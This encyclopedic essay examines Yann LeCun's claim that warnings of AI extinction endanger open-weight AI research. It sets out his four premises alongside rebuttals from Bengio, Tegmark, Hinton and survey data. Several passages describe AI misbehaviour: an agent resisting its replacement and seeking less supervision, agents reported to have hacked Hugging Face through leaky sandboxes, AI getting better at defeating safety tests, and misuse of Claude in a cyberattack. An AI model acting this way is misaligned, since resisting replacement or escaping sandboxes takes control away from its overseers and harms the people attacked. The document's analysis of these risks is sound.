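# Yann LeCun's claim that AI doomerism threatens open research and progress

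## LeCun's argument and its background

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped found deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data that underlies nearly all of today's AI. Since 2023 he has argued that AI poses no existential risk, meaning no risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He also argues that warnings of extinction do harm because they push governments towards rules that would end freely shared AI and leave the technology with a handful of companies. He calls the people who give these warnings "doomers", a disparaging name for anyone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction.

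LeCun's position has barely changed in three and a half years. In October 2026 he told a reporter that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The next month he wrote on X that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had been hyping dangers for years "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic says it never sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

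### LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark

LeCun received his doctorate in Paris in 1987, then spent a year in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton. From 1988 he worked at Bell Labs, where he developed convolutional neural networks, a design for recognising images that banks later used to read cheques. He has taught at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to build its AI research laboratory, and from 2018 he was the company's chief AI scientist. He told US senators in September 2023 that his work there did not involve developing products or policies (*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) is the written version). But in an interview with TIME that year, *Yann LeCun*, he said, "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent."

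LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. AMI builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of actions. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and are trained mainly to predict text, are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has continued to campaign for open AI since leaving Meta. With colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit, he started Project Tapestry, in which partners in many countries would train one shared model while each keeps its own data local. In a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, he said he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but it "didn't quite fly" (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

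LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". Hinton, LeCun's former supervisor, worked at Google until 2023. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, where he founded the AI institute Mila, and he and LeCun have run conferences and research programmes together. In July 2023 Bengio told a Senate subcommittee that progress in AI had led all three laureates to revise their estimates of when machines would match the breadth of human thinking, which researchers had once thought was decades or even centuries away (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). That progress frightened Hinton and Bengio. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

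LeCun has quarrelled most publicly with Max Tegmark, who comes from outside the field. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. As its president, he gave the Senate five recommendations for US policy in October 2023, in the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

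### The spring and summer of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wanted governments to regulate more, require independent audits before training and track large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Tegmark and Elon Musk, but no laboratory paused.

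LeCun answered within days. People were "hyperventilating about AI risk", he wrote on X on 2 April, only because they believed in a "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute somebody switches on a superintelligent system; DailyAI reproduced the post along with many of his others from that year. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.)

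In May Hinton left Google, warning that AI systems were becoming more dangerous as they grew more powerful, TechSpot reported. He later said he had left to "speak freely about the existential threat". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it, but Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark did, along with more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic.

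Two weeks later, at a Meta research event in Paris, LeCun dismissed the fear of extinction as "preposterous", as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. He also told journalists there that locking AI research away because of such worries would be a serious error, according to BOOM's *'Preposterously Ridiculous'*. Later in June he argued against Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto.

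In July Meta released Llama 2, an LLM that businesses and researchers could download and use for free. LeCun, who had long wanted the company to be bolder about releasing its work, welcomed the step, but others did not. A Stanford researcher compared Meta giving away its technology to making "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store", a remark that TIME put to LeCun. From then on, the argument about extinction was also about a product released by LeCun's employer.

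### Open and closed models

An LLM is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Running the model requires the weights and enough computing power, so people without the weights have to go through somebody who has them. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, making it an open-weight model that people can download, run and modify. GPT-4 is a closed model because OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and sold access.

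Suppose a university laboratory wants to study how well a language model answers medical questions in Welsh. If it downloads the weights, it can run the model on its own machines, so patient records don't have to leave the building. It can train the model further on Welsh medical texts, which is called fine-tuning. When the model gives a wrong answer, the researchers can examine the network to trace which parts produced the error. They can store an exact copy so that another group can repeat the experiment in five years, and they can publish their altered version if the licence permits. The laboratory has to obtain the hardware for all this work.

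The same laboratory can use a paid service to send the model questions and receive answers, without needing expensive machines. But it cannot look at the weights, and it can fine-tune the model only if the company sells that option, and only within the company's limits. If the company replaces the model during the study, the researchers may be unable to reproduce their earlier results.

Open weights are contentious because a developer who releases them gives up control of the model. A company with a closed model can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. According to Faisal, Amodei told Congress in 2023 that once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can take the model back or monitor how people use it.

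In the strict sense, AI is open source only if its developer publishes the code and the details of the training as well as the model's weights. Llama 2 did not meet that definition. Meta called it open source but withheld the training data, as purists pointed out at the time, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*. LeCun, like the press, mostly uses the term more loosely to include open-weight models. In his UN speech he first recommended "open source AI platforms" and then corrected himself to "open AI platforms". When he predicts the end of open-source AI, he means models like Llama 2 as well as fully open ones.

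### The argument in four premises

LeCun has made his case in posts, interviews, speeches and testimony, seldom all of it in one place. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. There is no credible path from AI to human extinction.
2. Alarm about extinction moves governments to regulate AI research and development, and companies with closed models encourage this.
3. Such rules would end open-source AI.
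4. Control of AI by a few companies would be worse than the dangers of open access.

He concludes that the alarm is itself a danger.

Premise 1 is narrower than it may sound. LeCun told the journalists in Paris that machines would become more intelligent than people many years from now, but he denies that extinction follows. In a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that the scenarios in which AI escapes control and kills everyone rest on assumptions that are "mostly false". He singled out the assumptions that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and that an intelligent system will naturally want to take over.

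The words "research and development" matter in premise 2 because LeCun does not oppose all regulation. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote in November 2023, and he thought it necessary for something like driving assistance. He opposed regulating the research itself, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". The Future of Life Institute had suggested such a limit, using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which systems its pause should cover. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported his warning that rules of this kind could end in regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

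LeCun accuses Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of corporate lobbying, but he treats Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark as sincere people whose warnings the lobbyists can use. In October 2023 he told Tegmark that these three were "giving ammunition" to those who wanted a ban on open research, and two days later he wrote that Hinton and Bengio were helping such people "inadvertently". So premise 2 does not require that everyone who warns of extinction has a commercial motive.

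Premise 3 narrows the argument from regulation in general to open models. LeCun fears that open-source AI will be "regulated out of existence". One reason is that a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a small firm or a group of volunteers cannot. Another is that if a law required developers to monitor every use of a model, or to recall it on demand, a company with a closed model could comply, but a developer who had published the weights could not. A law could also ban the release of weights outright.

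Premise 4 is a comparison, and LeCun grants that openness has risks too. He told the senators that people would use AI "for good and bad ends" and that not every model can or should be open source. But on the Lex Fridman Podcast he called the concentration of power in closed systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argues that no assistant can be free of bias, so a society needs many different ones, for the same reason that it needs a varied press. If a few companies in the United States and China owned them all, those companies would control "people's entire digital diet", and in his view democracy and the smaller languages and cultures would suffer. At the UN in 2026 he likened restricting access to AI on security grounds to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

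He expects research to suffer too. He told the Senate that AI "will progress faster, more reliably, and more securely" if it is open, because outsiders can test a model, find its weaknesses and build on it. In the 2024 interview he gave the example of Llama 2, which had been downloaded millions of times and which thousands of people had sent Meta ideas for improving. Fear can also do damage without any law. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* quotes an interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which LeCun worried about "scaring people away" from the technology.

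It is possible to accept some of the four premises and reject others. Musk has called AI a potential existential threat and signed the pause letter, yet he has also attacked OpenAI for keeping its models closed, as DailyAI pointed out. That comes close to accepting (4) while rejecting (1). Someone else might accept (1), finding the extinction stories absurd, but doubt (2) because they think legislators worry far more about fraud, deepfakes or hacking and would write much the same rules if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

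Premise 4 depends partly on premise 1. The comparison in premise 4 favours openness far more easily if extinction is not among the dangers of open access, and premise 1 excludes it from those dangers. LeCun acknowledged this when he told TIME that, for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". Premises 2 and 3 are predictions about how governments would behave, so readers can check them against what governments have done since 2023 without first settling whether AI could kill everyone.

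## Why LeCun calls extinction by AI preposterous

According to Kahn, LeCun said in Paris in June 2023 that it was "preposterous" to think people would accidentally build a superintelligent system that escaped their control before they noticed. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that at the same event he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines". He also expects machines to outsmart people eventually, so he needs reasons to think they would stay under control.

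### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun thinks people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which evolution gave to some animals. Humans, baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies, so they care about dominance and submission. Orangutans are clever, but they are not a social species and "don't have any desire to dominate anybody", he told TIME. Even among humans, he added, the most intelligent are mostly not the ones who want to lead. Engineers decide what a machine is for, so they can build machines that are "subservient to us", as he put it to The Hub, a Canadian news site.

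Bengio told The Hub that an AI could seek to preserve itself without any such drive, because it has to survive long enough to reach almost any goal. It may then need to control its surroundings, including people, whom it could please or fool. Suppose a company sets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to run a factory as cheaply as possible. If the managers plan to replace it with a system that has other priorities, a capable enough agent could work out that costs will stay lower if it isn't replaced. More money, more computing power and less supervision would also help it, as they would with nearly any other goal. Researchers call this tendency for different goals to lead to the same subgoals instrumental convergence.

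Tegmark also told The Hub that people who cut down rainforest for money have driven species extinct as a by-product. The orangutan is an awkward example for LeCun because palm oil growers have cleared much of its forest without any interest in dominating orangutans. His remark about human leaders has a similar weakness, since humans are in charge as the smartest species even though the smartest people may not lead them. Von Wendt (2023) argued this under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a commentary on the Munk Debate that openly sides with Bengio.

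Bengio's argument shows what a capable system could have reason to do, but not how likely it is to do it. One of von Wendt's readers accepted that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, yet thought this was little evidence of danger. If designers can give AI good goals fairly easily, bad ones will seldom arise in practice. The risk therefore depends heavily on how reliably designers can set a machine's goals.

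### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun believes he knows how to build AI that stays within guardrails. An LLM produces text one piece at a time, feeding each piece back in to predict the next, and its developers can make bad output rarer but cannot rule it out. He wants to replace this with a system whose built-in objectives prevent it from producing any output that breaks its guardrails while it carries out a task. People would still have to write the guardrails, but he told TIME that this was less difficult than people made out, because it was "somewhat similar to designing laws for people".

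According to Bengio, research in economics and in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward) suggests that "it's very hard to ask the machine to do what we intend". There will be some mismatch between what designers specify and what they mean, and a powerful system can amplify it. The comparison with laws supports Bengio as much as LeCun. Legislators leave loopholes and clever people find them, but courts and later laws repair the damage tolerably well because no citizen is far cleverer than all the judges combined.

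LeCun conceded to The Hub that he had not built his solution, "so we don't know if it works". Bengio has become more hopeful about engineering, and said in January 2026 that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). But he also warns that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). So both men think a safe design may be possible, but only LeCun is confident that engineers will have one in time.

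### Gradual progress and the jet engine

LeCun's favourite comparison is with the turbojet. He says that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anybody had invented one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable through decades of careful work, and he expects AI to follow the same course. He thinks researchers will build systems less intelligent than people, test them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and improve them bit by bit. He also expects that the data centre will have an off switch and that people will drop any design that turns out to be dangerous, as they dropped the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s.

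TIME's editors noted in response to this comparison that the trial and error that made flying safe had killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn that way because other people were left to investigate each crash, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. LeCun expects the early failures to be small because the early systems will be weak. Those failures would help engineers make strong systems safe only if weak systems go wrong in the same ways. Engineers learn little about how a stronger system would behave by testing one too weak to deceive them.

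Tegmark doubts that people would stop in time. He told The Hub that thinkers had for years advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet, teaching it to write code or teaching it to manipulate people, and that companies had done all three under commercial pressure. He also described how disaster could happen without AI rebelling. Companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, armies and governments face the same pressure, and people lose both control and their economic usefulness. An off switch offers little protection in this scenario, because whoever uses it loses to a rival.

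Bengio's main worry before the debate was deliberate misuse. He thought it "almost certain" that once very powerful AI was easily accessible, somebody would direct it towards a catastrophe, on purpose or through misunderstanding. LeCun replied that people with good intentions are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. However, a filter that misses one post can catch the next, while the victims of a new pathogen get no second chance. Tegmark particularly feared that kind of attack.

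### What LLMs do not understand

LeCun also thinks people are frightened of the wrong technology. He agrees that LLMs are unsafe, but he told the journalists in Paris that they are "not the future". He argues that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a system that learns from text misses it. An AI can pass the American bar exam but cannot load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". Citi Newsroom quotes him as concluding that AI had not yet reached the intelligence of a dog.

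Hinton disagrees with LeCun about what LLMs understand. He told an interviewer that the whole question was whether ChatGPT understood what it was saying, and that he believed it did, though it missed some aspects of the world. He rejected LeCun's view that a system must act on the world physically to understand it: "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists. They can't act on black holes" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, 2023).

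Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, this argument only implies that any danger would come later. He expects some other design to reach human-level intelligence, and his own company is trying to build one. Its safety would again depend on the guardrails.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the two sides met in Toronto to debate the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognitive science.

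The speakers summarized their cases in interviews with The Hub beforehand. Bengio said that people could misuse or lose control of machines smarter than themselves, and that such machines might be only years away. Tegmark said that AI's power was growing faster than people's wisdom in managing it. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". Mitchell went further, saying that AI systems had no desires or agency at all. She thought the press exaggerated what they could do. Newspapers had reported, for example, that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had steered the model with prompts and typed everything in. She also thought society was resilient enough to absorb the harm AI might do.

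Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds, but few did. Afterwards, 64% still agreed, siding with Bengio and Tegmark. The organisers decide the winner by the change in the vote, so they gave the debate to LeCun and Mitchell, with an official swing of 3 points (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put the swing at 4 points, perhaps because of rounding. The voting system had failed at the end, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people answered. The 3-point shift may therefore be due to chance.

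Von Wendt first listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, saying the figure was for superhuman AI, not extinction. He got it from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

### What other researchers believe

Hinton has objected that by treating the risk as minuscule, LeCun gives a great deal of weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. Bengio similarly complained in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun "doesn't know", and neither does anybody else. LeCun thinks the worried experts are a small minority, and wrote in his October 2023 exchange with Tegmark that very few of their academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios.

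That same month, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025).

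LeCun calls the idea of extinction by AI preposterous. He is right if he means that few researchers expect a catastrophe, but the median researcher puts the chance at one in twenty and so does not dismiss the idea as he does. At the Munk Debate, he compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The median researcher's estimate is five million times that figure.

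Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. Nobody has a record of successfully forecasting extinction, so even an unbiased survey measures opinion and not the risk itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

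*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, from November 2026, still uses the 2023 answers as a benchmark, comparing them with the answers of 241 LLMs to the same question. The newest survey of researchers asked about policy, and more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This does not directly contradict LeCun, since someone can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, but it does make it harder to describe the worried researchers as a handful of exceptions.

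Some of the researchers who disagree with LeCun work at the leading AI companies. In September 2026 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). A senior researcher at Anthropic also put it above 10% (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, sided with LeCun that month, writing of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). With opinion this divided, Hinton's objection is mainly a reason to doubt LeCun's certainty, and does not show that the risk is high.

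### LeCun's case in 2026

At a press conference in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun again called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that today's AI, outside mathematics and software development, only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, and that it is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. Park (2026) reported the remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news story.

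His record of predicting AI capability is poor. In June 2023 he predicted that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years, and he told The Hub that he would bet on their disappearance within five. He still has until 2028, but OpenAI and its rivals continue to build their strongest systems on models that learn to predict text. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI. LeCun's exception for mathematics is very large and covers that result, but it does not cover biology. OpenAI reported the same month that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins, some of which bound to their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, but a new protein that works is more than a reproduction of old knowledge.

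Progress has also been faster than the word "gradual" suggests. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version. Still, superintelligence did not appear overnight. None of these results shows that a robot can learn to load a dishwasher in ten minutes, so LeCun may yet be right about the physical world.

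None of this shows whether people can keep control of such systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models for developers to download. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management.

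This is a reasonable diagnosis, and engineers can build better sandboxes. A hack is also far less serious than extinction. But in Paris three years earlier, LeCun had been confident because he believed people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems without testing them thoroughly in sandboxes. If he is right about the cause of the hack, one of the world's richest AI companies failed to build a secure sandbox. His defence of the agents also does little to answer Bengio's worry that machines would do what people asked in ways nobody intended. They could do that without any wish to dominate.

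LeCun can answer that engineers learn from failures like this one, as they did with jets. But AI, unlike a jet engine, can get better at defeating its safety tests. LeCun himself says software is one of the two fields in which today's AI does more than repeat what people already know, and software skills are what an agent needs to break out of a sandbox.

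## The charge that alarm would hand AI to a few companies

On 29 October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Tegmark wrote to LeCun on X that he would "love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He listed seven people who had made that case, beginning with Alan Turing and ending with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

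In a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun answered that the last three people named were "doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He also accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. If the scientists' "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, the result would be what he and Tegmark would both call a catastrophe: "a small number of companies will control AI". NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quotes that part of the post.

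### Sincere scientists and interested companies

LeCun does not accuse the scientists of conspiring with the companies that profit from their warnings. The economist Bruce Yandle called such pairings "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the same laws because the legal shops were shut. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in a June 2023 essay. Fortune (2023) criticised the essay on other grounds but found the analogy worth considering.

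Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made a harsher charge that October. He said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. A Google memo leaked earlier that year shows that at least one person there was worried about the competition. According to DailyAI, the memo described open models as "faster, more customizable, more private" and said outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

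Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which was "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported. This is a good answer to Ng about Hinton's own motives, since he didn't have to resign from Google to protect its business. But it doesn't answer LeCun's version of the charge, in which Hinton helps the companies without meaning to, and his sincerity would only make his warnings more useful to them.

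LeCun was less consistent about the companies. He first wrote that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", according to VentureBeat. He thought a "superiority complex" led them to believe that they, but not the public, could be trusted with powerful AI.

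Hassabis denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He told CNBC that he worried about near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, and about bad actors misusing AI. In the longer term, he worried about whether people could control AI as capable as themselves. He wanted to discuss rules well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He said misuse was partly a question of "access to these systems", so he could be honest about his motives and still favour the limits on access that LeCun feared.

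### What LeCun would regulate

Ten days before the exchange with Tegmark, LeCun had told the Financial Times that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive". He said the companies asking for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He added that people had once made similar arguments for controlling the internet, and that it flourished because it stayed open and decentralised.

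He has no such objection to rules for products. TechRadar reported that when Wired asked him about the damage AI might do, he answered that companies using it in an industry such as pharmaceuticals would have to follow that industry's existing strict rules. He objects to regulating research partly because, as he argues in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, anyone who calls for it must think the people developing AI are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

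LeCun's distinction between research and deployment works well for driving assistance. A laboratory can train whatever network it likes, and the regulator gets involved when a carmaker wants to use it on the road. The distinction works less well for open-weight models. When Meta put the weights of Llama 2 online, it published research and also released a product. A regulator can still hold a hospital responsible for a medical chatbot built on Llama 2, but it has little power over an anonymous person who fine-tunes the model at home to write scams. If releasing weights counts as research, LeCun's principle exempts the step that his critics fear most. If it counts as deployment, the principle allows governments to test a model before its release, which is close to what Amodei now asks for.

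### Many assistants and a varied press

In a speech at the United Nations on 23 June 2026, LeCun again argued for many different AI assistants. According to Belshaw's transcript, he said that people with a question already ask an AI assistant instead of going to a library or a primary source. He added that assistants in smart glasses like the ones he was wearing would soon hear and see whatever their owners heard and saw.

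LeCun's argument depends most on his claim that no assistant can be free of bias. If a company could build a neutral one, it might be enough for everybody. If nearly everyone in Kazakhstan asked the same Californian assistant about their country's history, they would all get any mistake in its answers, and few would have a reason to notice it.

Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone, so LeCun wants them to build one together through Project Tapestry. Each partner trains a copy of the shared model and sends back only the changed weights. The project merges these weights into a better shared model, which each partner can then adapt into a version it owns.

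The first results, from sites in India, Australia and the United States, came out on 1 September 2026, and AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* openly reports the difficulties. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. The researchers also trained a model further on material from a particular culture. This changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

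That last finding is awkward for LeCun. If national versions differ in surveys but otherwise behave like the shared model, they offer much less variety than a diverse press does. But this is one early result, and the project plans to work on the problem next.

LeCun accepts that open weights do not solve the problem by themselves. He writes on the project's page that a few companies design most of the open models too: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." He also told the UN that "people will just use the best system that's around". He meant that an open model has to be good enough to win, but if people do choose this way, they might settle on one assistant even if the law allowed hundreds. Regulation is therefore not the only thing that could leave a few companies in control.

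LeCun was nonetheless optimistic about open-source AI. In the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, but within a few years cheap hardware running open-source software had replaced those products. LeCun called the same outcome in AI "inevitable". This seems to conflict with his fear that frightened governments will end open-source AI, unless he means that open models will prevail in the market wherever the law allows them.

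### The printing press and the missing recall

In his UN speech, LeCun compared AI to the printing press and called limits on access "medieval obscurantism". He had used the comparison the week before at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris to criticize an American order that stopped Anthropic from distributing its most advanced models. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral (2026). So he objects to restrictions even when they hurt Anthropic, the company he accuses of wanting them.

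The comparison is a fair reminder that people who decide which knowledge is dangerous are often protecting their own interests. It fits less well when AI does the work itself instead of informing somebody. A book on picking locks teaches one reader at a time, who still has to practise, whereas a model that can break into computers could attack thousands of them for someone who has learned nothing. In October 2023, Hinton compared open-sourcing AI to open-sourcing nuclear weapons: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." His comparison goes too far the other way, because open models, unlike nuclear weapons, have many uses in places such as schools and hospitals.

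The main objection to releasing weights, which Amodei put to Congress in 2023, is that nobody can take them back or monitor their use. Users can also strip out the guardrails. Bengio shares LeCun's worry about concentrated power but disagrees with him about open models. In April 2026 he warned that they could become an even greater danger than Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026).

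LeCun thinks these dangers are "very widely overstated". According to a summary by Richardson (2026) in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, he said in a conversation after his UN speech that obtaining a recipe is not the same as building a weapon, and that defensive uses of AI tend to keep pace with offensive ones. Amodei doubts that defence would keep pace in biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines.

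The two men's examples differ in how fast defenders can act. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into millions of people. LeCun's point about recipes still has force, because growing a virus takes skill and equipment that no model supplies. Researchers can try to measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and Amodei says that testing should settle the matter.

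Governments can break up a monopoly but can't bring back the victims of a pandemic, which seems to favour caution about releasing weights. But if LeCun is right that assistants will shape nearly everything people read, their owners could influence the voters whose support a breakup would need.

### The dispute with Anthropic

LeCun has increasingly directed this charge at one company, Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a cyberattack with almost no human oversight. When Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. He accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare governments into rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic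 of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Security specialists also complained that Anthropic had given defenders none of the technical traces that would help them recognise the attack, and one consultant rated its account "90% Flex 10% Value". These complaints are a good reason to want a better report, but they don't show that Anthropic exaggerated the attack. Because Claude is a closed model, the incident doesn't clearly support either side. Anthropic's control over Claude did not prevent the attack, which helps LeCun's argument. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because they were using its servers. If they had downloaded an open model and run it themselves, its developer could not have seen the attack in this way.

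On 22 November 2026 LeCun shared a video of Amodei's Senate testimony from July 2023 and accused him of "a new form of medieval obscurantism". He compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who he said had banned printing in Arabic to keep control of religious dogma. He also wrote that Amodei had been hyping the dangers of AI since GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019.

GPT-2 is LeCun's best example of a false alarm. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when it released only a reduced version of the model, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. The next day, New Scientist called the fears overblown. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese account of the quarrel, adds that researchers at Cornell later tested how credible the model's writing was. A version half the size scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full model 6.91, so OpenAI gained little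 by holding back the larger one. But OpenAI had not yet begun to sell access to its models in 2019, so protecting sales from open competitors is a poor explanation for its caution.

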